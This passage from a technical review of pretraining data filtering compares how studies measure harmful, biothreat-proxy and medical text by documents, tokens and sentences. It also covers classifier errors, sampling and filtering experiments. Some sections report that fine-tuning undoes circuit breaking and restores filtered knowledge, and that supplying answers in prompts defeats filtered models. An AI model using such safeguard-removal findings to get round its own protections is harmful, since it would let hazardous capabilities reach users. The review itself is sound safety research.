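Researchers have also counted other kinds of harmful text, usually in a single unit. In *Towards Safer Pretraining*, Mendu, Yenala and colleagues (2025) used the language model GPT-4 Omni to label three million web pages, one million each from Common Crawl and two corpora derived from it, C4 and FineWeb. They looked for five kinds of harm: hate and violence, misinformation and other ideological harm, sexual content, illegal activities, and self-harm. Biological weapons were not a separate category.

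Mendu and colleagues sorted pages into three groups. Toxic pages promote or enable harm, such as a forum that encourages eating disorders. Topical pages discuss a harmful subject without promoting it, such as a guide to recovering from an eating disorder. Safe pages do neither. Toxic content made up 2.1% to 4.1% of the web corpora they examined, and topical content made up 3.4% to 10.6%. A developer who counted both as harmful would report between 5.5% and 14.7%.

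The distinction between toxic and topical is also useful for biology. Many of the documents that O'Brien and colleagues' filter removed, such as the article about oil prices, would be topical at most under a similar scheme. Their filter has no topical category, so the same percentage can include both a news report about an outbreak and a laboratory protocol.

Mendu and colleagues' figures also show that a percentage can change when the unit and the type of source stay the same. In an earlier step, they used a prompt to catch any page remotely connected with their five harms, and it selected about 50,000 of one million random Common Crawl pages, or 5%. Their final labels classed at least 5.5% of pages as toxic or topical. The gap is small and the samples may differ, but the prompt was designed to include too much, so it should have selected a larger share than the final labels did.

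### Sentences that mention people

Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, used a much smaller unit, the sentence. They wanted to know whether filters for harmful text disproportionately remove text about women and about people from formerly colonised countries. They drew five samples of about 102,820 English documents each from Common Crawl and used software to find the names of real people, which gave about 128,000 mentions per sample. They then applied seven common filters to the text that named someone and recorded the percentage of sentences each filter removed.

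They reported the results separately for four groups of people. Weighting each group by its number of mentions gives these averages:

| Filter | Share removed |
|---|---|
| List of offensive words used for the C4 corpus | 2.6% |
| List of hate-speech terms | 0.46% |
| FastText toxicity classifier | 0.42% |
| Profanity classifier | 0.34% |
| Perspective, a toxicity classifier | 0.11% |
| Quality filter that favours text similar to Wikipedia | 15% |
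| Quality filter that favours text similar to pages shared on Reddit | 42% |

The first five filters are all meant to find offensive text, but the C4 word list removed 23 times as much as Perspective did. The last two filters, which look for low-quality writing, removed far more than any of the toxicity filters. The share removed also varied by group, with the C4 word list removing 4.2% for Western women and 2.3% for Western men.

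Stranisci and Hardmeier measured only text that mentions a person whom they could match to a database, which leaves out most recipes, product pages and software manuals. The five toxicity percentages could therefore be higher or lower for all sentences on the web. Stranisci and Hardmeier also describe the filters as applying to "sentences or documents", so the filters may not all have worked on the same unit.

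### Why the percentages cannot be compared

| Study | What counts | Out of | Percentage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rathi and Radford | Documents with any medical token | Documents, probably educational web pages | 77% |
| Rathi and Radford | Documents that a classifier flags as medical | The same documents | 18% |
| O'Brien and colleagues | Documents with two or more blocklist terms | English web pages | 8.42% |
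| O'Brien and colleagues | Those that a classifier also scores above 0.5 | The same web pages | 0.94% |
| Mendu and colleagues | Web pages that a language model labels toxic | Web pages from three corpora | 2.1–4.1% |
| Stranisci and Hardmeier | Sentences with a word from the C4 list | Sentences that name a known person | 2.6% |

Some of the difference between the 0.94% for biothreat proxies and the 2.1–4.1% for toxic pages may come from earlier cleaning. O'Brien and colleagues worked with a corpus whose makers had already removed low-quality pages, while Mendu and colleagues included pages from Common Crawl itself. Some may also come from the threshold of 0.5, since a lower threshold would have raised the 0.94%. The two figures therefore don't establish that the web has two to four times as much toxic text as biothreat proxy text.

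The two kinds of document may also differ in length. Suppose toxic pages are half as long as the average page, perhaps because many are short forum posts, and flagged biology documents are twice as long as the average page. Toxic pages would then hold about 1% to 2% of the tokens and the biology documents about 1.9%, so the difference would largely disappear. These lengths are guesses, but neither study's headline percentages rule them out.

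Shares of sentences are even harder to compare with shares of pages. If 2.6% of sentences contain a word from the C4 list, and those sentences are scattered at random, about 41% of 20-sentence pages would contain at least one such sentence. Offensive words tend to cluster on the same pages, so the real figure would be lower, perhaps much lower, and finding it would require counting the pages directly.

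Comparisons within a study are more reliable, because the text stays the same and only the rule or the unit changes. In Rathi and Radford's data, changing the rule for classifying a document as medical raises the share of documents counted from 18% to 77%. In O'Brien and colleagues' data, adding a classifier reduces the count ninefold. Both effects are larger than the estimated twofold gap between document and token shares for the blocklist, so the choice of rule may matter at least as much as the choice of unit. This may not hold for rarer material in longer documents, where the gap between units grows.

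### What developers disclose

Stranisci and Hardmeier surveyed 55 technical reports on English language models and related datasets to find out how developers filter harmful text. They found no mention of such filtering in the reports on ten models, including GPT-4, Claude, DeepSeek-V3 and Grok-2. Other reports gave few specifics. For example, the developers of Google's Gemma models wrote that they used simple rules and classifiers to remove harmful or low-quality content.

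Stranisci and Hardmeier also found that disclosure had worsened over time. The creators of C4 released both a filtered and an unfiltered version, so other researchers could examine what the filter had removed. With a few exceptions, more recent developers have released neither their filtering code nor its results. This agrees with what O'Brien and colleagues found.

Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes an open-weight model that the company trained on 23.8 trillion tokens. Reflection AI writes that it removed duplicate text, filtered out sexual and other unsuitable content, and removed or redacted personal data. It does not report the amount of safety filtering in any unit. The company plans to add detection for individual harms, which suggests that it did not filter specifically for biological weapons.

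The same part of the report is more precise about later stages of training. Reflection AI states that safety examples made up 1.6% of the data it used to tune a separate safety model, and that Beam refuses or redirects 88.9% of harmful requests. A similar percentage for pretraining data would need several more decimal places, because 0.01% of Beam's corpus is 2.4 billion tokens. O'Brien and colleagues' full set of proxy papers contains about 150 million tokens, judging by the 305 million tokens in two passes over it. If all of those papers were in Beam's corpus, they would make up 0.0006% of it, which rounds to 0.00% at two decimal places.

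## How labelling errors depend on the unit

The percentages for real corpora come from word lists, classifiers and language models, all of which make mistakes. Some mistakes depend on the subject, as when a filter for virology flags a news story about an epidemic. Others depend on length. For example, a rule that works well for a one-page document can fail for a book.

### From parts of a document to one label

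Most classifiers can process only a limited amount of text at once. *Efficient Classification of Long Documents Using Transformers* (2022) lists four ways to handle longer documents: cutting off the text beyond the limit, using a model with a higher limit and a form of attention that takes less computation, splitting the document into chunks and combining the results, or classifying only selected key sentences. Counting blocklisted terms requires no trained classifier, and dividing the count by the document's length gives a density.

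Truncation, or cutting off the end of a document, does little harm if most documents are short. *ItColBERT* (2026), a study of a search model for Italian text, checked four test collections against a limit of 512 tokens. In three of them, at most 1.4% of the documents exceeded the limit. In the fourth, every document did, and the model read only 20.2% of the collection's tokens. Truncation explained why two rounds of extra training had failed to improve the model's results on that collection.

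Mendu and colleagues trained HarmFormer, a classifier for harmful web pages, starting from a model designed for long inputs. It reads up to 1,024 tokens, which covers most or all of a typical web page but only 13% of an 8,000-token paper and 0.7% of a 150,000-token book. Doubling the limit from 512 to 1,024 tokens raised the F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) from 0.83 to 0.85. The gain was probably small because many web pages are short or reveal their subject early. A hazardous paragraph in a paper's methods section would usually lie beyond either limit, so software would have to split the paper first.

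When software splits a document into chunks, it usually gives the document the highest score of any chunk. O'Brien and colleagues' test, whether at least one chunk exceeds the threshold, is equivalent. *HealthPrompt* (2022) uses the same rule to classify patients' records. Mendu and colleagues used it with 500-character chunks to test Perspective, the toxicity classifier, on whole web pages. *ItColBERT* used 2,000-character chunks that overlapped by 200 characters, so that a sentence at a boundary would usually appear whole in one chunk.

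The main alternative is to average the lists of numbers a model uses to represent the chunks, then classify the result. *Classifying Long Clinical Documents with Pre-trained Transformers* (2021) does this and also tests small models that learn how to combine the chunks. Cutting the text only at the ends of sentences made little difference to performance in that study, so mid-sentence cuts may affect a classifier less than they affect a count of hazardous chunks.

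### Why long documents attract false flags

Suppose a classifier wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless chunks, its mistakes are independent, and one flagged chunk is enough to remove a document. A harmless document of *n* chunks stays in the corpus only if the classifier gets every chunk right, so the chance of wrongly removing it is 1 − 0.999ⁿ. The table gives this chance for chunks of 500 tokens, both under this rule and under one that requires two flagged chunks.

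| Harmless document | Chunks | Falsely flagged if one chunk is enough | Falsely flagged if the rule requires two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short page, 500 tokens | 1 | 0.1% | 0% |
| Web page, 1,000 tokens | 2 | 0.2% | 0.0001% |
| Paper, 8,000 tokens | 16 | 1.6% | 0.01% |
| Book, 150,000 tokens | 300 | 26% | 3.7% |

The hypothetical corpus of a million documents contained 650 hazardous documents. Even if this classifier caught all of them, it would also wrongly flag about 2,140 harmless documents, so document prevalence would appear to be 0.28% instead of 0.065%. About 1,980 of the false flags would be web pages and only 13 would be books, but the books would contain nearly as much text as all the falsely flagged web pages.

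Real mistakes are not independent, since a history of medicine may cause false alarms in dozens of chunks and a cookbook in none. If a false alarm on one chunk always meant a false alarm on every chunk of the same book, the rate would be 0.1% for documents of any length. The rate for real books should therefore be between 0.1% and 26%, and a developer would have to test the classifier on books to measure it.

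A developer could use a stricter threshold for long documents. To keep a 300-chunk book's false-flag rate at 0.1%, the rate per chunk would have to be about 0.0003%, and a threshold that strict would probably miss many hazardous passages. The developer could instead keep the per-chunk rate at 0.1% and flag a book only if at least two chunks are flagged. This reduces the book's false-flag rate to 3.7%, but a book with hazardous content in only one chunk would stay in the corpus.

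Longer chunks also reduce false flags, because the classifier has fewer chances to make a mistake. At the 8,192-token limit that O'Brien and colleagues worked with, the book has 19 chunks, and a false-flag rate of 0.1% per chunk gives it a 1.9% chance of being falsely flagged. However, their main threshold was so low (0.0105) that their false-flag rate per chunk was probably well above 0.1%. At 2%, the book would have a 32% chance of being falsely flagged. But longer chunks surround a hazardous paragraph with more harmless text, which may make it harder to detect.

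Counting terms has a similar problem, because O'Brien and colleagues' two-term rule ignores document length. If listed terms appeared at random in harmless text, on average once every 5,000 tokens, the blocklist would flag 1.8% of 1,000-token pages, 48% of 8,000-token papers and practically every book. These figures exaggerate the effect, because real terms cluster in documents on certain subjects.

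The exact wording of such a rule also matters. O'Brien and colleagues describe theirs as requiring "two or more" terms in one sentence and "more than two" in the next. Requiring three terms instead of two would cut the hypothetical rate for short pages about fifteenfold, to 0.1%, but would only halve the rate for papers, to 22%.

### What averaging hides

Averaging a classifier's scores across a document's chunks can miss a single hazardous paragraph, though it does not flag documents simply for being long. Suppose the classifier scores the hazardous chunk of a 12,000-token paper at 0.95 and each of the other 23 chunks at 0.002, for an average of 0.04. In a 150,000-token textbook with the same paragraph and the same scores elsewhere, the average is 0.005. At a threshold of 0.0105, an averaging rule would flag the paper and miss the textbook, while a rule that uses the highest score would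 flag both.

A density is also an average, so it falls when a hazardous passage is part of a long document. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's experiments with removing text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. One method used a list of names that deserve extra caution and measured how densely they occurred in each document. If a 300-token passage contains ten such names, they make up 3.3% of its tokens, but only 0.08% of the tokens in the 12,000-token paper and 0.007% of those in the textbook. A developer could avoid this dilution by measuring the density in each chunk and keeping the highest value.

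Another method in the same study also averages, though less obviously. Chen and colleagues compared how well an ordinary model and a model specialised in harmful text predicted a document, and labelled it harmful if the specialised model predicted it significantly better. The usual measure of prediction, perplexity, averages over all tokens, so the specialised model's advantage on one paragraph could disappear when averaged with thousands of tokens that both models predict equally well.

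The choice between the highest chunk score and the average therefore matters most for long documents with a little hazardous text, where document and token prevalence also differ most. Averaging only the few highest chunk scores is one compromise. A document with one false alarm would then score lower than under the highest-score rule, and a hazardous paragraph would count for more than in a full average.

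### Two F1 scores that measure different things

The best document classifier that Rathi and Radford trained reached an F1 of 0.941 on their test set, and their best token classifier reached 0.894. Documents may well be easier to label than tokens, but these scores do not establish it, because the researchers scored the two classifiers against different reference labels. Claude Sonnet 4, a language model, labelled the documents, while the token labels came from a sparse autoencoder. Each score measures agreement with its own reference, and either reference may be wrong.

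The document score also counts a long article and a short page equally, so it would barely show whether the classifier made most of its mistakes on the longest documents. The token score gives a long medical passage more weight than a short one.

Even careful reviewers could have a token-level F1 below 1 because they place the boundaries differently. Suppose two reviewers mark the same 300-token paragraph as medical, but one also includes a 60-token introduction. They agree that the document contains medical text and roughly where it is, but the F1 between their token labels is only 0.91.

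Labelling errors also depend on the kind of text. Rathi and Radford tested each token classifier on a test set of web pages and on a validation set with the same mix as its training data, about three-quarters academic papers and one-quarter web pages. The final classifier scored 0.894 on the test set and 0.856 on the mixed set. All the other token classifiers they list also scored lower on the mixed set. The academic papers included biology and chemistry, which are harder to separate from medicine.

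### How a sparse autoencoder labels tokens

Few datasets come with a label for each token, so Rathi and Radford created their own labels. They took their 600 medical features from a sparse autoencoder with about 16,000 features, which other researchers had trained on Gemma 2 9B, a Google language model. One language model described the text each feature responded to, and another sorted the descriptions into medical and non-medical. Rathi and Radford discarded features whose descriptions scored poorly on an automatic check.

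A token counted as medical if at least two features responded to it strongly, meaning at least four standard deviations above their average. The researchers required two because the feature descriptions were unreliable and some general health features also responded to biochemistry, which the filter was supposed to leave in. The last step extended the label to neighbouring tokens, and the researchers repeated it until no more tokens qualified.

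The step that extends labels to surrounding text has a much lower threshold than the step before it, so a label could spread from a correctly labelled word into the ordinary text around it. Rathi and Radford described the labels as mostly good but noisy, and expected that a good classifier would not match them perfectly.

Running a model of nine billion parameters over a whole pretraining corpus would take too much compute, so the researchers used the autoencoder on only 128,000 documents. They then trained a much smaller classifier to reproduce the labels, using 8.2 million tokens from those documents, half of them medical. The classifier is a linear probe, a weighted sum of another model's internal activity. They preferred this simple form partly because it is less likely to fit accidental patterns in noisy labels.

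The underlying model has to read the text on both sides of a token. In the sentence "The virus spread through the office network", a model that reads from left to right has only "The" as context when it reaches "virus", which is not enough to show that the sentence is about computers. Rathi and Radford trained one model to read forwards and another to read backwards, and gave the probe the internal activity of both.

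A small pair of such models, with 122 million parameters in total, reached a test F1 of 0.880, compared with 0.812 for a probe on ModernBERT-large, which is about three times the size. A larger pair reached the final 0.894. ModernBERT-large and all the other models in the comparison also read in both directions, so these scores show the value of a specialised model but not how much the second direction adds. The models behind the classifiers read blocks of 1,024 tokens, so a token near the edge of a block still has little context on one side.

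### Training on coarser or weaker labels

Sparse autoencoders may not have suitable features for every subject, and experts are more likely to label whole papers than individual words. Rathi and Radford therefore tested whether a token classifier could learn from coarser labels. Claude Sonnet 4 labelled whole sentences or documents, and each token received the label of its sentence or document. So the word "the" counted as medical in a medical article and as non-medical in an article about farming.

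Token classifiers trained on these labels were only slightly worse at reproducing the autoencoder's labels than a classifier trained on the token labels themselves. This is surprising for the document labels, since about half the tokens in documents that the researchers' document classifier flagged are not medical. The mistakes probably cancel out. Ordinary words occur in both medical and non-medical documents, so the classifier learns little from them, while "catheter" occurs almost only in medical ones. Training on corpora that the researchers filtered with these classifiers also gave only marginally worse results.

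This is encouraging for biology, where the available labels mostly describe whole papers. But biothreat proxies may be harder to separate from general biology than medicine is from everything else, because the two kinds of biology paper share much of their vocabulary and differ in their purpose or in a few details. The medical experiment does not test this.

Rathi and Radford also tested the effect of poor labels. They trained a weak classifier on a model with 13 million parameters and used it to label new text. They then trained a classifier on their largest pair of models using only those labels. With token labels, this second classifier outperformed the weak one, but with document labels it was consistently worse.

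The number of examples may partly explain why the token classifier tolerates labelling errors better. Half of the training set contains about four million labelled tokens but only 64,000 documents, so the token classifier has many more examples over which to average out its teacher's mistakes. Whatever the cause, a developer with poor labels has a reason to train on tokens, even if the filter will later remove whole documents.

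### When the test text differs from the corpus

A classifier's test score measures its errors on the test text, which can differ from the corpus in length and subject. Chen and colleagues had no labelled documents, so they used language models to write them. The harmless ones were answers to ordinary chemistry and biology questions, and the harmful ones were answers to questions from the WMDP test. A version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet given written instructions on what counts as harmful scored highest, with an F1 of 0.96. A much smaller model the researchers trained on labelled examples scored 0.94.

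Chen and colleagues then scanned the corpus with the small model and tried adding the higher-scoring model as a second check. Together the two models filtered worse than the small model alone. Chen and colleagues suggest that real pretraining documents differ too much from the synthetic ones. Length and mixed content may be part of that difference. A synthetic document that answers one question is about one subject, so a single label fits all of it, but a real document can be harmless except for one paragraph.

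Mendu and colleagues' results show that a tool's errors can change with the unit. Their prompt for GPT-4 Omni had a precision of 0.87 and a recall of 0.79 on web pages, compared with 0.72 and 0.91 on a public set of labelled sentences. It missed a larger share of the harmful pages than of the harmful sentences, but its flags were wrong more often on sentences than on pages. The two test sets also differ in source and in the harms they cover, so length may not be the only cause.

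O'Brien and colleagues reported a recall of about 98% for their blocklist, and a precision of 58% on a set made from scientific papers and rewritten versions of them. Precision fell to 44% on a set that also included web pages. The blocklist had already flagged every web page in that set, so every harmless one was a false alarm. The set therefore included no web pages that the blocklist had missed, and the 98% is weak evidence about recall on web text. Recall is probably lower there, because a short forum post is less likely than a paper to contain two listed terms.

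### How well people agree

Researchers usually check automatic labels against human judgement, but people also disagree. Two experts, each with more than five years of experience, independently labelled 491 web pages for Mendu and colleagues. Their agreement was 0.77 on Krippendorff's alpha, a scale on which 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Many of the pages had been selected by an earlier step as possibly harmful, so they were probably harder to judge than random pages. When the experts disagreed, they discussed the page and refined the guidelines.

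The studies described here do not report a comparable figure for passages or tokens. Agreement on exact boundaries is probably lower, for the reason the 60-token introduction illustrates. But reviewers might agree more often about whether a single paragraph is hazardous than about a whole document, because they would not have to decide how much hazardous text makes a document hazardous. A study could separate disagreement about boundaries from disagreement about what is hazardous by asking experts to mark spans and counting overlapping spans as agreement.

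Errors can also accumulate from one labeller to the next. The GPT-4 Omni prompt caught 79% of the pages the experts labelled toxic, and HarmFormer, trained on the prompt's labels, caught 81% of the pages the prompt labelled toxic. If HarmFormer caught none of the pages the prompt missed, it would catch about 64% of those the experts labelled toxic. Its recall against the experts' labels is probably somewhat higher, but the 81% measures only its agreement with the prompt.

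### Correcting for a classifier's mistakes

When hazardous text is rare, even a very accurate classifier can flag more harmless text than hazardous text. Tests for rare diseases have the same problem. Epidemiologists describe a test by its sensitivity, or recall, and its specificity, the share of healthy people it correctly clears. For a corpus, specificity is the share of harmless text that the classifier does not flag.

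The measured prevalence is the sum of correct flags and false alarms:

measured prevalence = true prevalence × sensitivity + (1 − true prevalence) × (1 − specificity)

Suppose 0.03% of the chunks in a corpus are hazardous, and the classifier has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 99.9%. It correctly flags 0.027% of all chunks and wrongly flags 0.100%, so only about one flagged chunk in five is hazardous, and the measured prevalence is 0.127%, more than four times the true figure.

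Solving the equation for the true prevalence gives the Rogan–Gladen estimator:

true prevalence = (measured prevalence + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

With the numbers above, this is (0.00127 + 0.999 − 1) ÷ (0.9 + 0.999 − 1), or 0.03%.

The correction works only if the developer knows the specificity very precisely. Assuming 99.92% rather than 99.9% raises the estimate to 0.052%. Assuming 99.88% lowers it to 0.008%, and assuming 99.87% makes it negative. Measuring specificity to within 0.02 percentage points would require carefully checking roughly 96,000 harmless chunks. Errors in sensitivity matter much less. Assuming 80% rather than 90% would give an estimate of 0.034%.

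Specificity also depends on the unit and the source, so one value is not enough for a whole corpus. In the table of false flags, it is 99.8% for web pages, 98.4% for papers and 74% for books. Half of the books in the hypothetical corpus are hazardous, but this classifier would flag 63% of all the books. Correcting that figure with the specificity for web pages would leave it almost unchanged.

O'Brien and colleagues' blocklist is a more extreme case. Its scores on the set made from scientific papers imply that it flagged about 54% of the non-proxy documents there, a specificity of 46%. On the web corpus it flagged only 8.42% of all documents. Its specificity must be far higher on web pages, because putting 46% into the formula gives an impossible prevalence of about minus 100%.

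Checking a sample of the flagged documents avoids the problem because it measures precision on the corpus itself. O'Brien and colleagues used Llama 3.3 70B to label about 75,000 web pages that their blocklist had flagged, as extra training data for their classifier. According to the published totals, it labelled 11% of them as proxy material. If these pages were a random sample of those flagged, proxy documents would make up 11% of the flagged 8.42%, or about 1% of the corpus. Their filter removed a similar share at the 0.5 threshold, but its classifier was trained partly on the same Llama labels, so the agreement is not independent evidence.

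This estimate leaves out the documents that the blocklist missed. To estimate how many there are, a developer would also need to check a random sample of unflagged pages. If reviewers found no proxy material in 3,000 of them, up to about 0.1% of unflagged pages could still contain it, at the usual 95% confidence level. The estimate for the corpus would then be between 1% and 1.1%. For content whose true prevalence is about 0.03%, the same uncertainty would be larger than the prevalence itself.

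### Drawing a sample

A sample of chunks can be much less informative than its size suggests, because chunks from the same document tend to be alike. If the first chunk of an article is about surgery, the second probably is too. The intraclass correlation, ρ, measures this resemblance. It is 0 if chunks from the same document are no more alike than chunks from different ones, and 1 if they always have the same label. A sample that takes *m* chunks from each document has a design effect of 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ. Dividing the number of chunks by the design effect gives the size of an equally precise sample of unrelated chunks.

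For example, a developer might label all 16 chunks in each of 1,000 papers. If ρ is 0.3, the design effect is 5.5, and the 16,000 chunks give about as much information as 2,900 unrelated ones. Labelling one chunk from each of 16,000 papers would give 5.5 times as much information for the same amount of reading, although reviewers would have to open more papers.

ρ depends on how the hazardous text is spread within documents. In the hypothetical corpus, both chunks of a web page always have the same label, so ρ is 1 for web pages and labelling the second chunk adds no information. Each hazardous paper has only one hazardous chunk out of 16, so ρ for papers is close to 0, and reading whole papers loses almost no precision. Medical text is probably somewhere in between, since medical articles usually have medical content in many places but not in every sentence.

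The same applies even more strongly to tokens. Rathi and Radford's test set has 820,000 tokens. Their training set has about 64 tokens per document, and if the test set is similar and ρ is 0.4, the design effect is about 26. The test set would then be equivalent to about 31,000 independent tokens. That is still enough to measure accuracy to within about 0.4 percentage points, but treating all 820,000 tokens as independent would make the result seem about five times as precise as it is.

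The developer must also decide how to choose the documents. If every document has the same chance of selection, a random sample of 10,000 from the hypothetical corpus would contain about 9,900 web pages, 99 papers and one book. Six or seven of the documents would be hazardous. The sample would give an unbiased but imprecise estimate of document prevalence.

This kind of sample gives a poor estimate of the removed share, because the result depends heavily on whether the sample includes a hazardous book. About six samples in ten would include none, and would typically give an estimate near 0.4%. A sample with one hazardous book would give about 1.75%. The true figure is 1.07%, which hardly any sample of this size would give.

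The alternative is to choose documents in proportion to their length, by picking a random token and taking the document that contains it. A sample of 10,000 draws would then include a hazardous document about 107 times, and the share of hazardous draws directly estimates the removed share. The corpus has only 100 books, so some would be drawn more than once, and each repeat would count again without being reread. Without these savings, reviewers would read about 3.3 times as much text as in the even sample, because the average draw is a longer document.

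A developer can use either sample to estimate the other figure by reweighting the documents. To get document prevalence from a length-proportional sample, the developer weights each document by the inverse of its length, so a 150,000-token book counts 1/150 as much as a 1,000-token page. To estimate token prevalence, reviewers need to judge only the text around each randomly chosen token. But about three tokens in 10,000 are hazardous in this corpus, so most samples of 10,000 tokens would contain zero to six hazardous ones.

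## Pretraining experiments that remove documents or tokens

Counts and classifier scores describe the text a filter removes. To measure how the removal affects the model, researchers train one model on the filtered corpus and another on the unfiltered corpus, then compare the two on the unwanted subject and on everything else. O'Brien et al. and Chen et al. did this for weapons-related text, removing whole documents. Rathi and Radford compared removing documents with removing tokens, using medicine as the unwanted subject. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) reports a similar comparison with different filter settings.

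### Removing whole documents

O'Brien and colleagues trained a 6.9-billion-parameter model on unfiltered data until it scored just over 50% on WMDP-Bio, then used the rest of their computing budget to train models of the same size on filtered data. Their strong filter deleted every document with two or more blocklist terms. Their weak filter did the same in the main corpus, but during annealing it deleted only documents that the classifier also flagged. Both filters removed 8.42% of the documents in the main corpus, so the results are a poor guide to how well the narrower filter, which removed 0.94%, would work.

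The researchers tested the models on multiple-choice questions and on a cloze version, in which the model is never shown the options together. They scored the cloze version by checking which answer the model assigns the highest probability, after adjusting for length. This makes it harder to guess the answer from the wording of the options. The filtered models scored at about chance on the cloze questions. On the multiple-choice questions, they scored lower than the unfiltered model but higher than models with circuit breaking, a method that disrupts a trained model's internal activity when it processes harmful text.

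O'Brien and colleagues tested the filtered models on 53 of the 57 subjects in MMLU, a collection of exam questions, and on common sense and reading comprehension. They found no overall loss outside biology, even though the documents that the blocklist flagged probably held about 18% of the corpus's tokens, going by the earlier estimate from computing costs, and much of that text was harmless. A web corpus covers most general subjects many times over, so the remaining text may have been enough. The tests may also be too coarse to detect small losses, and the researchers warn that removing so much data could change a model in ways that standard benchmarks miss.

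They then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on chosen text. They used 305 million tokens of biothreat-proxy papers, which took about 17 hours on two processors. The filtered models resisted for the whole run of about 10,000 steps, whereas attackers can usually undo safeguards that developers add after pretraining within a few hundred steps. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly undid circuit breaking but left the filtered models' scores unchanged. One would expect this if circuit breaking hides knowledge the model still has, while filtering prevents the model from learning it.

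Filtering does not stop a model from using information supplied after pretraining. The researchers wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of proxy papers, and the filtered models answered them well when the relevant abstract was in the prompt. No model, including those with both filtering and circuit breaking, withstood fine-tuning combined with a prompt that contained the answer.

Chen and colleagues at Anthropic found a smaller effect. They trained pairs of models and drew the filtered corpus from a larger pool, so that both models in a pair saw the same number of examples. At the threshold they chose, accuracy on WMDP questions fell from 33.7 ± 0.4% to 30.8 ± 0.4%. Guessing would score 25%, so the filter removed about a third of the unfiltered model's gain over chance (2.9 of 8.7 points).

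Chen and colleagues found no significant loss in prose, code, mathematics, general exam questions, or questions on chemistry and biology. The mathematics results were noisier than the rest, and overly aggressive filtering mostly reduced performance on chemistry and biology. The unfiltered model had learned little of the tested material, so there was little knowledge for the filter to remove. They do not report how much text the filter deleted, which prevents a comparison of its effect per deleted document with that of O'Brien and colleagues' filters.

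### Masking and removing tokens step by step

Suppose a corpus contains the sentence "The nurse will insert the catheter before lunch", each word is one token, and a token filter has labelled "insert the catheter" as medical. The table shows what the model reads at each step under the two methods that Rathi and Radford tested.

| Word to predict | Loss masking: the model reads | Token removal: the model reads | Does the error count? |
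|---|---|---|---|
| will | The nurse | The nurse | Yes |
| insert | The nurse will | The nurse will | No |
| the | The nurse will insert | The nurse will (blank) | No |
| catheter | The nurse will insert the | The nurse will (blank) (blank) | No |
| before | The nurse will insert the catheter | The nurse will (blank) (blank) (blank) | Yes |
| lunch | The nurse will insert the catheter before | The nurse will (blank) (blank) (blank) before | Yes |

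The two methods start to affect learning differently at "before". Loss masking trains the model to predict "before" from a context that includes "catheter". This updates the parts of the model that process "catheter", so the model can learn something about how the word behaves. With token removal, the model learns only that "before" can follow three blanks.

The blanks and the masked words still take up space in the training block. If the filter labels 20% of tokens, a block of 2,048 tokens trains the model on only about 1,640 predictions. A document filter leaves no gaps because other documents fill the block.

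### Comparing filters of equal size

Score thresholds on a document classifier and a token classifier aren't directly comparable, so Rathi and Radford set both by the share of tokens removed. They chose several points between 3% and 50% and trained a model with 521 million parameters at each. They then measured each model's loss on medical papers from PubMed and biology papers from bioRxiv. A good filter raises the loss on the medical papers without changing the loss on the biology papers.

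Token filtering worked better than document filtering. At any given medical loss, the models trained with it had a lower biology loss. This fits the finding that only half the tokens in the documents the classifier flagged were medical.

The test may have slightly favoured token filtering. In the last of several cleaning passes, the researchers removed unrelated tokens from the test papers with the same autoencoder method that had produced the token classifier's training labels, so the test and the filter shared a word-level definition of medicine. Measuring loss also makes loss masking in particular look more effective than it is, because masking acts directly on loss. The later tests with medical questions are important for both reasons.

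### What the compute slowdown measures

Rathi and Radford also trained models of several sizes, from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, on the unfiltered corpus and on corpora with document filtering, loss masking and token removal. They summarised the results as a compute slowdown, where compute means the total amount of arithmetic that training takes:

compute slowdown = compute spent on the filtered model ÷ compute an unfiltered model needs to reach the same medical loss

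To find the second quantity, they plotted the unfiltered models' medical loss against compute on logarithmic axes, joined the points with straight lines, and read off the compute that corresponded to the filtered model's loss. For the largest models, the slowdown was about 30 for document filtering and more than 7,000 for token removal. An unfiltered model could therefore match the token-filtered model's medical loss with less than a seven-thousandth of the compute.

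These ratios can be converted to model sizes. The researchers gave larger models proportionally more text, so compute grew roughly with the square of the number of parameters. A slowdown of 30 means that a filtered model with 1.8 billion parameters predicts medical text about as well as an unfiltered model with 330 million. For a slowdown of 7,000, the equivalent unfiltered model has about 22 million.

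The larger figure, 7,000, is also less certain. The stated range of models, from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, spans a factor of only about 890 in compute. If the smallest unfiltered model had 61 million parameters, the researchers had to extrapolate to reach 7,000. This would not affect the ranking of the methods, but it might affect the exact number.

The ratio also makes differences in loss look large, because loss falls slowly as compute grows. If loss were proportional to compute raised to the power of −0.1, a made-up but plausible exponent, a slowdown of 30 would mean a medical loss 1.4 times the unfiltered model's, and a slowdown of 7,000 would mean 2.4 times the unfiltered model's. Token removal would still be much more effective, but a reader who saw only the two slowdowns might think it was over 200 times more effective.

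The slowdown grew with model size for both kinds of filter. Starting loss masking 40% of the way through training made the filter about ten times less effective than starting at the beginning, so a developer who applies a precise filter only to the last part of training would lose most of its benefit.

### Answers to medical questions

After some extra training in the question format, the largest models could answer questions well enough to have their knowledge tested. The filtered models scored around chance on two sets of medical exam questions, one of them from US licensing exams. Token filtering lowered scores more than document filtering on the licensing questions and on the medical subjects in MMLU.

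The effect on biology is less clear because the paper describes it in two different ways. The main text reports no noticeable drop in performance on any subject the filter was meant to leave intact. The caption of the corresponding figure reports slightly lower biology scores after token filtering, and equal performance from the token and document filters on those subjects. Any drop in biology scores was probably small, but token filtering's advantage on biology loss did not lead to better biology answers.

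Rathi and Radford also asked the models common health questions and had Claude Sonnet 4 judge the answers. According to the text, models trained with token filtering gave answers that were 10 times less correct and 4 times less relevant and coherent than the unfiltered model's, but according to the caption, the drop was up to 20 times for correctness and 3 times for relevance and coherence. Document filtering had a weaker effect according to both. One filtered model described bone cysts as a type of bacteria and then kept repeating the word "bacteria". Filtering degraded answers to general instructions unrelated to medicine only very slightly, though this result came from a single training run.

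### Teaching filtered models to refuse

A developer may want a model both to lack the answers to hazardous questions and to refuse them. Earlier studies of toxic text found that models trained on less of it were sometimes harder to teach to recognise or refuse it. Rathi and Radford tested whether the same happens with knowledge. They trained their largest models to refuse health questions and answer general instructions normally, then tested them on new examples of each.

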